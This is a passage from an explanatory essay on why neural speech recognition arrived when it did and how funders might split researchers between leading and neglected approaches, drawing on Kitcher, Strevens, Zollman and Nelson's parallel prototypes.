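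Hardware is the strongest part of the case, and a rough calculation can show how strong. The arithmetic in one pass of backpropagation over the training speech is proportional to the number of weights times the number of slices, so multiplying weights by hours gives a fair comparison between networks. Two entries below are estimates, with the 1999 network's size based on ICSI's finding that about 25 slices per weight worked best, and the Bing network's on the dimensions of its layers. The 2004 entry is based on the assumption that each network in the DARPA-funded tandem system learned from half of the 2,000 hours available.

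| Network | Weights | Hours of speech | Million weights × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management hybrid, early 1990s | 0.3 million | 4 | 1 |
| ICSI's largest broadcast news network, 1999 | about 2 million | 142 | about 280 |
| Tandem system for telephone speech, 2004 | about 8 million | 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| Bing network, 2010 | about 19 million | 24 | about 460 |
| Switchboard network, 2011 | 45 million | 309 | about 14,000 |

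The Switchboard network needed more than 10,000 times as much arithmetic per pass as the hybrid of the early 1990s, and about 50 times as much as the ICSI network of 1999. The ICSI network had taken three weeks to train, so a job 50 times as large would have taken the same machine almost three years. If computing power for a fixed budget doubles every 18 to 24 months, a 50-fold increase takes 8 to 11 years, which puts the first affordable version between 2007 and 2010. On these figures, the neural groups of the 1990s could not have produced the 2011 result, which arrived at about the time one would expect.

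### The case that it could have come sooner

The same table also supports the opposite view. The Bing network needed only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as ICSI's 1999 network. Pretraining added more passes, so the full difference was larger, but a group willing to wait a few months could probably have trained such a network around 2000. If the assumption about their training speech is right, the 2004 tandem networks took more than half as much arithmetic per pass as the Switchboard network did seven years later. The group that trained them saved time by using only part of the recordings in the early rounds, so the total may have been lower, but it was clearly working near the scale that later transformed the field.

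The 2004 group used that computing power to make extra features for a GMM. The hybrid design was by then well over a decade old, and using tied states as outputs required no new mathematics. People held back from combining these things partly because they believed a network could not handle thousands of outputs. Few groups could test that belief with modern amounts of speech.

Something similar happened to a second good idea. The time-delay network of 1989 applied the same weights at successive points in time, but speech researchers later gave up on such networks. Deng and colleagues suspect that time was the wrong axis. An HMM already handles sounds that come early or late, so sharing weights across time adds little. Sharing them across neighbouring frequencies helps because it compensates for differences in the size of people's vocal tracts. Researchers found this out around 2012, on TIMIT,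 which had been available since the early 1990s.

A good objection is that having enough computing power for one successful run doesn't mean a group could have found the right recipe. Deng and colleagues describe the original recipe as resting on "a lot of intuitive guesses", and say that even with graphics processors training was too slow to test which of them mattered. According to Hinton and colleagues, those processors sped up training by 10 to 100 times. A group in 2000 that needed three months per run could have tried about four versions a year. It would also have had to choose the right depth, outputs, features and starting weights with no evidence that any of them would work.

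The small size of the neural community probably slowed that search, which more groups could have divided among themselves. Even so, a modest speed-up seems most plausible. In the early 1990s, no amount of funding would have made deep networks win on large vocabularies, except perhaps enormous spending on special hardware. By about 2004, several well-funded groups trying deeper hybrids with context-dependent outputs would have had a reasonable chance, and their success would have brought the change forward by perhaps five years. That estimate could easily be too generous, because it assumes people would have asked the right question at the right time.

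### A different route, and the role of hardware

Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, says the decisive inventions were long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network from 1997, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from 2006. His history does not give the Toronto method a central place.

An LSTM deals with the shrinking error signal by giving the network memory cells. In the now standard form, each cell updates its contents by

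new contents = f × old contents + i × new input

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. When f is close to 1, the cell keeps its contents almost unchanged, and the error signal can travel back through hundreds of steps without fading.

With CTC, nobody has to say which slice belongs to which sound. The network outputs either a sound or a blank at each slice, and merging repeats and then deleting blanks turns these outputs into text. If the word "at" is spread over three slices, five output sequences reduce to it: aat, att, −at, a−t and at−, where the dash is a blank. Training raises the total probability of all five. A network trained with CTC therefore doesn't need a GMM-HMM to label its training speech first, as a hybrid does.

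In 2009 an LSTM trained with CTC won three international contests in reading connected handwriting. Schmidhuber believes these were the first such contests won by a deep learning system. Alex Graves, who had done much of this work, then moved to Hinton's laboratory, where a stack of LSTMs set a new record on TIMIT in 2013. None of these systems used unsupervised pretraining.

Schmidhuber is describing his own Swiss group's work and admits to being "obsessed with proper credit assignment", but the dates show that pretraining was not the only way to make deep networks work. That makes the revival look less like a lucky accident in one laboratory. The dates do not show that speech recognition would have changed much earlier. The main ingredients of LSTM existed in 1997, but the contest wins came 12 years later, on what Schmidhuber calls the "faster computers of 2009". The TIMIT record came after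 companies had switched to DNNs. Two groups with different methods and funders broke through in the same year, as one would expect if both had been waiting for hardware.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, named this kind of dependence in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. One of her main examples is deep networks, which need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel. The chips that made this practical were built for video games, and Nvidia released the software that opened them to general computing only in 2007 and 2008.

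Speech recognition fits the idea of a hardware lottery well. EM training is easy to spread across many ordinary computers, so the machines of the 1990s suited the GMM. ICSI tried to get around this by having its own machines built, which shows that a funder can keep an idea going while ordinary hardware doesn't suit it. But custom hardware was expensive and soon out of date, and an idea that suits no existing machine may just be a bad one. The lottery also makes the low scores of the 1990s harder to interpret, because they depended on the available computers as well as the methods.

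### Recognisers now

For some years after 2012, engineers kept the HMM and improved the network inside it. Microsoft's 2017 system combined LSTMs with several kinds of convolutional network, which slide the same weights over the sound. One of these convolutional networks descended from the time-delay network of 1989. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that the system got 5.8% of words wrong on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers doing their normal job. Another group's transcribers, who listened many more times and heard whole conversations, had got only 5.1% wrong.

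The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly have no HMM, pronunciation dictionary or separate search over phones. They have an encoder, which turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers in figures updated to March 2026. The most accurate usually combine a Conformer encoder with a transformer decoder. A Conformer uses convolution to pick up local patterns and attention to pick up distant ones. Attention lets each moment of sound draw directly on any other. The transformer, a network built mainly from attention, produces the text one piece at a time, taking into account the text so far. In many of the best systems, the decoder is a large language model already trained on text alone.

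CTC is still used where speed matters. The best CTC system on the leaderboard ranked 34th, with 7.40% of words wrong, but it ran about five times as fast as the most accurate system, Transcribe, from the Canadian AI company Cohere. Transcribe had an error rate of 5.42% averaged over eight English test sets. Cohere released a successor on 7 December 2026. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports an error rate of 4.39% for the successor, behind only two commercial services. The same article puts the older Transcribe at 6.26%, higher than its March figure of 5.42%, so scores from the two dates are not directly comparable. The leaderboard's organisers had changed the tests in between, and *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) describes the addition of private recordings that cover five accents.

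Other tests give quite different numbers. In September 2026 a recogniser from the Chinese company StepFun took first place on a separate index with an error rate of 1.7% (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026). Word error rate also treats all words alike, an old complaint that matters more now that software is starting to act on what people say. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognisers on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and commands. Two of them each got about 10% of words wrong, but one preserved 87% of the critical values and the other only 79%.

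## How can a funder tell a neglected approach from a failed one?

People retell the story of neural speech recognition because the networks won. Several other groups tried to replace or repair the GMM-HMM before 2010, and they lost despite having reasonable arguments and some good results. Someone who studies only the winner may take its stubborn supporters, poor early scores and shortage of computing power for signs of promise, but the losers often had them too.

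### What became of the other challengers

In November 2006 and February 2007, the US government's Disruptive Technology Office sponsored two workshops where specialists named promising directions, especially ones with little or no funding. *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Baker, Deng and colleagues, contains the speech group's response, a useful list of rival approaches that preceded the group's better-known 2009 survey. The group saw the HMM's assumption that slices of speech are independent as a prominent weakness, and several of the approaches it favoured tried to fix that weakness.

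| Approach | How it differed from the GMM-HMM | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment models | Score a whole stretch of sound, such as a phone, as one unit | Never displaced the HMM |
| Hidden trajectory models | Follow the smooth movement from one sound to the next | Best single system on TIMIT until a neural network narrowly beat it in 2009 |
| Articulatory models | Represent the movements of the tongue, lips and other parts that shape speech | Never displaced the HMM |
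| Graphical models | Let designers add links between variables, for instance between neighbouring slices | Never displaced the HMM |
| Template matching | Compares new speech directly with stored recordings | Common before HMMs, attracted new interest in the 2000s, then faded again |
| Conditional random fields | Score a whole sequence of labels at once, combining overlapping clues | Did better than HMMs in some experiments, but never displaced them |

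The evidence for some of these was respectable. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, conditional random fields combine different descriptions of speech sounds much more effectively than HMMs do, and so make fewer errors.

None of the six is the basis of the leading recognisers of 2026. Of the seven challengers, only neural networks came back and took over, which suggests a revival rate of one in seven, or 14%. That estimate is nearly worthless, because even if the seven were a random sample of unfashionable approaches, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4% to 58%.

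They are not a random sample either. Six of them interested a panel of experts in 2006, and two of its members, Li Deng and James Glass, had worked on trajectory and segment models themselves. Approaches too weak to interest any panel are missing, so the true rate is probably lower. The losses were also connected, because people left the other approaches once neural networks took over. Deng's group at Microsoft was among the first to switch.

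It is not even clear what should count as the return of an old approach. *Learning Dependencies of Discrete Speech Representations with Neural Hidden Markov Models* (2022) puts links between neighbouring slices of speech back into a neural model, partly because people hear phones as segments. Attention in today's recognisers also relates different moments of sound. So the problem that worried segment modellers turned out to matter, though their method did not last. Some other approaches may still be neglected. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports the view of Chin-Hui Lee, another member of the panel, that the field never adequately explored some important approaches it had passed over.

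### Experts predicted the wrong revival

Kenneth Church, who helped bring statistical methods back into the study of language in the 1990s, expected them to lose ground in the 2010s. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes a field that swung every 20 years or so between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which starts from rules and theory. It lists empiricism as leading in the 1950s and 1990s and rationalism in the 1970s, followed by "2010s: A Return to Rationalism?".

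Church's other reason, besides the dates, was that researchers had already made most of the easy gains from counting short sequences of words. The next generation would have to deal with words that depend on others far away in the sentence, a problem the linguist Noam Chomsky had raised in the 1950s. The historical pattern was weaker evidence, because Church drew the swings by hand to make a point, and a reviewer objected that they implied a peak of rationalism in the 1930s, when both camps were prominent.

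The article appeared in October 2011, the year of Microsoft's Switchboard result. Ten years later, Church and Liberman (2021) acknowledged in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the next generation had rebelled, but wrote that the rebellion "took an unexpected turn with the revival of Connectionism", an older name for work on neural networks. Church had correctly predicted that distant words would matter, but he hadn't expected neural network researchers to be the ones who handled them.

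Church and Liberman also say that the seeds of the next fashion are always visible in groups that seem marginal at the time. Even if true, this gives a funder little help, because the groups working on segment models and templates were marginal too. The people they cite as having kept going, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, all had ideas that eventually succeeded.

Surveys of speech researchers give a broader picture. Every six years, Roger Moore asked people at a leading workshop when various things would happen. From 2003 one item was that most recognisers would have "completely abandoned" the HMM. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the answers:

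| Survey | People responding | Median year | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 105 | 2040 | 41% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2033 | 29% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 9% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2025 | 0% |

Most of the leading systems now have no HMM, so the 41% who answered "never" in 2003 look badly wrong. Those who named a year did better, and their mean answer was 2029 (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). The survey item is only indirect evidence about neural networks, because the systems that took over after 2009 kept the HMM. But it shows how permanent an established method can look to the people who work with it, even six years before most of them change their minds.

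Funders did not see all of these opinions at the time. The answers to the first survey, in 1997, were so negative that workshop participants agreed not to publish them because they feared the effect on funding agencies. The answers came out eight years later.

### Five signs of promise

If experts cannot predict which approach will succeed next, a funder might look for signs in the research itself. The table gives a rough judgement on five such signs, using only what people could have known in each year.

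| Sign | Neural networks in 1995 | Neural networks in 2005 | Losing approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores keep improving with data or computing | A little evidence | Yes | Yes, including the GMM-HMM |
| A named obstacle is likely to lift | Yes | Yes | Yes, template matching |
| Errors differ from the incumbent's | Yes, on a small task | Yes, on large tasks | Probably common |
| Success on a neighbouring task | Yes, on easier speech tasks | Mixed | Yes, conditional random fields and graphical models |
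| A test shows that the incumbent has a ceiling | No | An early version | Yes, since it favours every rival |

By 2005 the neural groups had good evidence on scale from ICSI's network-size experiment, whereas in 1995 they had little more than a comparison of two network sizes on Resource Management. But the GMM-HMM was improving with scale as well. Baker and colleagues called more training speech for the task the best proven way to improve existing recognisers, and said that performance had not levelled off. By 2010 two other researchers, Steven Wegmann and Larry Gillick, thought that such gains had slowed and might have ended. A funder therefore learns little from a rising curve for one method. The funder would need curves for both methods on the same recordings, and even then experts might disagree about how the curves would continue.

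A funder can correctly predict that an obstacle will disappear and still back the wrong approach. Neural networks needed faster computers, and anyone in 1995 could foresee that computers would get faster. But template matching needed them too, and Baker and colleagues thought it had a future because storage, computing power and collections of speech had all grown so much. They also noticed that chip makers were turning to parallel processors because faster single processors would begin to melt. They concluded that speech researchers should redesign their search programs, but did not mention that parallel chips would also suit neural networks.

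A funder can easily misread a newcomer's different errors, because a bad recogniser also makes unusual mistakes. Suppose an incumbent gets 10 words in 100 wrong, and a newcomer gets 20 wrong, independently of the incumbent. On average, both get only two of the same words wrong, so combining them could greatly reduce errors if a program can tell which one to trust. A newcomer that gets 99 words wrong will also sometimes be right where the incumbent is wrong, but no program could reliably pick out those cases.

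The better test is whether combining the approach with the incumbent beats the incumbent alone. Neural networks passed it on Resource Management in the early 1990s and on large tasks by 2005. But the test is not very demanding, because combining several recognisers' outputs works even when all of them are GMM-HMMs. Baker and colleagues list this technique among the field's major advances. The hidden trajectory model also made very different errors from the 2009 network, but it still lost.

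In 2005, success on neighbouring tasks would have misled a funder. Neural networks had done well on single sounds and small vocabularies by 1995, as many methods do, but ten years later much of machine learning had lost interest in them. Baker and colleagues told speech researchers to look to machine learning for new ideas, and named graphical models and conditional random fields among the methods getting "impressive results on a wide variety of tasks". A funder guided by those results would have chosen those methods. The evidence that favoured networks came slightly later, from images in 2006 and handwriting in 2009.

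### Testing the incumbent's assumptions

The remaining sign comes from an experiment in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (Wegmann and Gillick, 2010) to find out which of the GMM-HMM's false assumptions caused its errors. Researchers knew that neighbouring slices of speech are not independent and that bell curves fit them imperfectly, but they had no good measure of how much each false assumption mattered.

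The two researchers, at the speech company Nuance, used *Wall Street Journal* sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Their recogniser was deliberately simple, with 1,500 tied states and one bell curve per state. It got about 18% of words wrong.

They matched every slice of the test speech to an HMM state, using the correct transcript. Then they pooled the slices belonging to each state and rebuilt every sentence, replacing each slice with a random one from the same state's pool. A rebuilt sentence had the same words, states and length as the original, and consisted entirely of real speech. But its slices were independent, as the HMM assumes.

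They also made versions that were only partly random. A state lasted 3.4 slices on average before the next one began.

| Test speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Real slices | 17.7% |
| First real slice of each state, repeated | 23.8% |
| Random slices | 0.6% |
| First random slice of each state, repeated | 4.4% |
| First slice of each state real, the rest random | 5.7% |

Using all the random slices instead of one repeated slice removed 86% of the errors. Doing the same with real slices removed only 26%, because each real slice mostly repeats the information in the one before it.

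The bell curves fitted the random slices as badly as they fitted the real ones, yet the recogniser made almost no errors on the random slices. Wegmann and Gillick concluded that dependence between slices was a major cause of errors, and that the shape of the curves mattered much less. Their result also helps explain why engineers multiply the language model's score by a constant, which compensates for an acoustic model that counts the same evidence several times.

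One objection is that the random slices came from all 18 speakers mixed together. When the researchers drew each sentence's slices from a single speaker, the error rate rose to 2.0%, though they suspected this was partly because the pools were then very small. A more serious limitation is that independent slices contain more information than real ones, so no model could be expected to reach 0.6% on real speech. The experiment identified a fault but did not measure how much fixing it would help.

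The evidence for a ceiling is weaker still. Using ten bell curves per state cut the error rate from 18% to 12%, and larger, more sophisticated models brought it below 6%. Wegmann and Gillick believed this was close to the best a single HMM could do on that test with standard training, but they had not proved it. An HMM with enough states and rich enough distributions can in principle represent much dependence, so a ceiling applies only to a particular kind of system.

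A funder reading the study in 2010 would probably have backed segment or graphical models, which directly address the independence assumption. Wegmann and Gillick mention both as alternatives that researchers had already explored at some length. The DNN hybrids that prevailed over the next two years kept the HMM and replaced its bell curves, which the study had found were mostly not to blame for the errors. Wegmann and Gillick had said, however, that better models of sound would still reduce errors.

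Ravuri and Wegmann (2016), in *How Neural Network Depth Compensates for HMM Conditional Independence Assumptions*, partly resolved the puzzle by running the same kind of test on neural hybrids. Extra layers brought little benefit when the slices were independent and helped more as the slices became more dependent, so deep networks seem to have been compensating for the HMM's fault without removing it. Their performance still fell substantially as the test speech became more realistic. The 2010 diagnosis was therefore largely right, but it did not identify the solution.

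Such tests were cheap and could have begun earlier. By 1998, Wegmann, Gillick and colleagues at the company Dragon Systems had tried a forerunner that used artificial speech generated by the model itself. They concluded that recognisers would make very few errors if real speech fitted the model's assumptions. According to Grantome, the follow-up to the 2010 study at ICSI cost the US National Science Foundation $200,000 over two years. Wegmann and Gillick complained that earlier researchers had built ever more elaborate models and judged them by word error rate, without first checking how speech departed from the older models.

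### Which signs discriminate?

None of the five signs, in its simple form, distinguishes neural networks from the approaches that failed. Two become more useful when a funder asks for stronger evidence.

If an approach makes different errors from the incumbent, that is stronger evidence of its promise when combining the two still helps as the incumbent gets better. An addition that only makes up for a weak system's flaws should help less as that system improves. In Morgan and colleagues' work for DARPA, neural features removed about a tenth of the errors in both the smallest and the largest GMM-HMM system, though the test sets differed. The expectation that an obstacle will soon lift is also better evidence if someone has already paid to reduce the obstacle a little and measured the result, as ICSI did when it trained larger networks on its own special machines.

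In 1995, neural networks passed neither test, and their best combined results came from a 1,000-word task. By 2005 they had passed both. Baker and colleagues offered no comparable results for segment models, templates or the other approaches they recommended. That may be because those approaches were worse, or because nobody had paid for experiments on that scale. Nobody can show that an approach improves with funding until someone funds it, so a funder who wants this evidence may have to pay for the experiments.

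These two tests are also easy to choose now that everyone knows which approach won, and one success cannot show how often they would pick out a failure. Even in 2005, the tests supported neural networks mainly as an addition to the GMM-HMM. They gave a funder good reason to pay for larger experiments, but little reason to expect networks to replace the GMM within about seven years.

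## How much effort should go to the less promising approach?

A funder who decides to support a second-best method must also decide how much of the field should work on it. Kitcher (1990) formulated this as a mathematical problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, and most later work on it starts from his model.

### Dividing a hundred researchers

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so each chemist, reasoning alone, uses them. If X-rays cannot reveal this structure, the whole community fails. Kitcher also gives a real example, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, but a few geologists such as Alexander du Toit kept developing the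 idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if each of them was being unreasonable.

In the model, each method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it. The chance starts at zero, rises with each person added, and levels off at a ceiling set by the method itself. One simple version is

p(n) = m(1 − exp(−n/20))

where n is the number of researchers and m is the ceiling. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and m is 0.6 for the leading method and 0.3 for the other. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

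| Leader / other | Leader works | Other works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.593 | 0.118 | 0.641 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.589 | 0.190 | 0.667 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.570 | 0.259 | 0.682 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.674 |

The best split is 63/37 in favor of the more promising method, which is barely better than 60/40. Dividing the field helps because the more promising method is overcrowded. The hundredth person to join it raises the field's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points, while the first person to try the other method raises that chance by about 0.6 points. Yet at every split in the table, a researcher who only wants to be using the method that works is better off joining the more promising one.

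Whether the field divides at all matters much more than the exact split. Any split from 50/50 to 80/20 comes within 1.5 percentage points of the best result, and assigning just ten people to the less promising approach achieves about half of the possible gain. But in a field of 25 researchers or fewer, everyone should work on the more promising approach, because it is not yet overcrowded.

### What moves the best split

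These results depend on the methods being independent, and Kitcher himself made a different assumption. To simplify the algebra, he supposed that the two methods could not both succeed. If both return functions have the form m(1 − exp(−kn)) and N people are available, the best number to put on the leader is then

n = (kN + ln m₁ − ln m₂) / 2k

In the example, k is 1/20 and the formula puts 57 people on the leading method and 43 on the other. The chance of success is 83%, because the second method now works only in cases where the first fails. This assumption can be realistic. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research sometimes has only one right way to proceed, and nobody knows in advance which it is.

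Correlated failure has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both methods rest on a false assumption and will fail however many people work on them, while their ceilings remain 0.6 and 0.3 overall. The best split moves to 71/29, and dividing adds only about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. In the extreme case, where the second method can work only if the leader can too, nobody should work on the second. Funding two nominally different methods can therefore give almost no protection against failure.

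Suppose the original numbers describe ten years of work and only total researcher-years matter. With a five-year deadline, the best split is 75/25. With less than about two and a half years, everyone should work on the leading method, because the field won't have time to exhaust that method's easy gains. This calculation assumes that both methods mature at the same speed. A method that needs faster computers, as neural networks did in the 1990s, does even worse under a short deadline, because hiring more researchers won't make those computers arrive sooner.

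A minimum team size has a less regular effect. If a team of fewer than 30 people achieves nothing, 63/37 is still the best split, but 80/20 becomes slightly worse than not dividing at all, because the work of the 20 is wasted. Once the minimum passes 37, the best number of people for the second method rises with it, reaching 50 when the minimum is 50. If the minimum is 51, the field cannot staff both methods and everyone should join the leader. Kitcher examined a smoother version, in which returns rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. He found that the field should not divide when one method could absorb everyone before its returns levelled off.

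Uncertainty about m, the second method's ceiling, need not change the best split for a decision made once. If m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, independently of the leader's ceiling, the best split is the same as if m were 0.3, because the errors in the two directions cancel. The best split does change if the funder may have ranked the methods wrongly. With a one-in-four chance that the 0.6 and 0.3 ceilings are the wrong way round, the best split is 56/44, and putting everyone on the supposed leader succeeds only 52% of the time.

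| Change to the example | Best split | Chance of success | If everyone joins the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 37 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| The methods cannot both succeed | 57 / 43 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 30% chance that a shared assumption sinks both | 71 / 29 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The second can work only if the leader can | 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five years instead of ten | 75 / 25 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
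| Two years instead of ten | 100 / 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Teams need at least 50 people | 50 / 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Teams need more than 50 people | 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One-in-four chance that the ranking is wrong | 56 / 44 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

All of these numbers depend on someone being able to estimate a method's prospects. The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that Kitcher's model and its main successors rely on the unstated assumption that people can predict what future research will find. Speech researchers' record of predictions supports this objection, which weakens the case for any particular split. But it weakens the case for putting everyone on the top-ranked approach at least as much, because that policy has the worst results when the ranking is wrong.

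### Competing for credit

Researchers might spread themselves across approaches without a funder's help if they want credit as well as truth. In Kitcher's model, whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each person's chance is smaller when a method is crowded, so some people switch to a less promising method with fewer competitors.

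The same thing happens in the worked example if a coin toss decides which team gets the prize when both methods succeed. If everyone starts on the leading method, people switch to the other one until the split is 80/20, where nobody gains by moving. The field's chance of success is then 67%, close to the best possible 68%, although nobody was trying to help the field.

Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and very little to a close second. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of distributing researchers among rival programmes for society's benefit. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Under the rule, people on a weak programme get nothing if the strong one beats them, so fewer people join the weak programme than if every success earned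 a reward. In the worked example, the priority rule splits researchers 80/20 between the strong and weak programmes, while rewarding every success splits them 72/28, which is slightly closer to the best split. The example therefore gives more support to the claim that credit divides labour well than to the claim that the priority rule does it best.

The models of Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions, such as that researchers know how many people are using each method and how each method responds to extra staff. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, describes how he and Ryan Muldoon criticised the models for this. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes the first result is correct, even though the rule discourages anyone from checking. NIST scored the speech recognition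 systems, which partly protected the field from that problem.

Credit-seekers can also get stuck on the leading approach. If the less promising approach needs a team of at least 20, the first person to switch has no chance of the prize, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In the example, 20 people who switch together each raise their chance of the prize from 0.60% to 0.67%. But if the approach needs 30 people, switching together would lower each member's chance to 0.55%, even though it would raise the field's chance of success from 60% to 68%. Only someone who cares about the field as a whole has a reason to fund that move. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, makes the related point that institutions inside and outside science, as well as individual ambition, shape how researchers divide between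 approaches.

Dasgupta and Maskin are less optimistic about competition, finding that a prize for the winner leads teams to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two teams choose how far to depart from a standard project. Departing further costs more but makes it less likely that both teams will fail.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize, which they split if both succeed. Each has a 50% chance of success, but they use the same approach, so they succeed or fail together. Society gets a solution half the time, and each team expects a quarter of the prize. If one team switches to an unrelated approach with the same chance of success, society gets a solution 75% of the time, and each team's expected share rises to 37.5%. The team that switched receives only half of the benefit it created, and its rival receives the other half. If switching costs the team 15% of the prize, it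 will not switch, although the benefit to society would be worth 25% of the prize.

The two results are more compatible than they seem because they rest on different assumptions. In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, researchers choose from a fixed list of separate methods, and competition spreads them across it. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, researchers choose how different their projects will be, and more distinctive projects cost more. Speech groups in the 1990s were closer to Dasgupta and Maskin's model, since a group that left the GMM-HMM had to rebuild its own speaker adaptation, training tools and sometimes computers.

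### Slower news

The models so far leave out that researchers change their minds as results come in. Zollman (2007) simulated a community whose members repeatedly choose between two methods. Everyone knows how often the old method works, but they have to try the new one to learn how often it works. Each researcher uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates their estimate of the new method using their own results and those of some colleagues.

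Underrating a new method is harder to correct than overrating it. Researchers who overrate it use it, see it fail and correct themselves, but those who underrate it stop using it and get no more evidence, so the mistake can last forever. Suppose the old method works half the time and the new one 55% of the time. In 20 trials, the new method still has a one-in-four chance of succeeding fewer than ten times. If everyone hears about the first unlucky trials at once, everyone may give up. If results spread slowly, some groups carry on long enough to find out that the new method is better.

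Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about each other's results were sometimes more reliable, but they were also slower to settle on the right answer. In a later paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he says that diversity should last long enough that people "do not discard theories too quickly", but no longer. Holding firmly to initial opinions can have the same effect as knowing less about others' results. Combining the two is worse than either alone, because the community then never agrees.

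The result holds only when learning is hard. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran such models with many more settings and found that less communication helped only when the community was small, each round brought little data and the two methods were nearly equal. With more evidence, full communication was faster and about as reliable.

DARPA's speech groups shared results at regular meetings, so they were closer to the tightly connected communities that Zollman warns about. But restricting communication would have been a poor fix, because the meetings also spread good techniques quickly. In Zollman's model, researchers abandon a method as soon as it looks worse, and no funder pays them to continue. A real funder can keep work on the minority method going by supporting a few groups for a fixed period, without hiding anyone's results.

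### Mavericks on a landscape

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who explore instead of choosing from a list. The model is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one way of studying a topic, and its height represents how important the results would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Simulated researchers start on the flat part and see only their own surroundings. "Controls" climb without regard to anyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that others have visited, and "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones.

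Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took 6,075 steps, and ten followers never found both. A population of 400 followers explored 17% of the worthwhile squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were helping followers get unstuck. Since unconventional research probably costs more, they recommended a small number of mavericks among many followers.

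*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traced much of this to two programming errors in the code. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. The followers used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule had "greater than", so a lone follower on flat ground stepped back and forth between two squares forever. After both errors were corrected, ten controls reached both peaks in every run, in 107 steps on average. Ten mavericks did so in only 75% of runs, and took 121 steps when they succeeded.

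The stimulation effect also disappeared when Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups' discoveries separately, because the mavericks accounted for the whole gain. A hundred followers explored 23% of the worthwhile squares on their own and 21% with 50 mavericks around. On more rugged landscapes, where neighbouring approaches can differ greatly in value, learning from others made no difference to how good a solution people found. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends part of the original idea. She blames implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction.

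The case for funding mavericks depends on the shape of a landscape that no funder can see, and it assumes that research is free and that every visit reveals a square's true value. Alexander and colleagues point out that if visitors sometimes misjudge a square, mavericks may miss a peak for a long time because they avoid squares others have visited. By 2005, researchers had already explored neural speech recognition and underestimated it, so a funder looking only for new ideas would have passed over it.

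### Parallel prototypes

Economists came to this problem through weapons development. Richard Nelson worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and many of his colleagues thought the military should start several competing designs and choose between them later. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines an example that Nelson published in 1961.

In Nelson's example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and its test flights show whether the design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that it is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs $100 million and 50 months, but still produces a usable aircraft. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good one if there is one. Nelson assumes that each month of delay costs $1 million.

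| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
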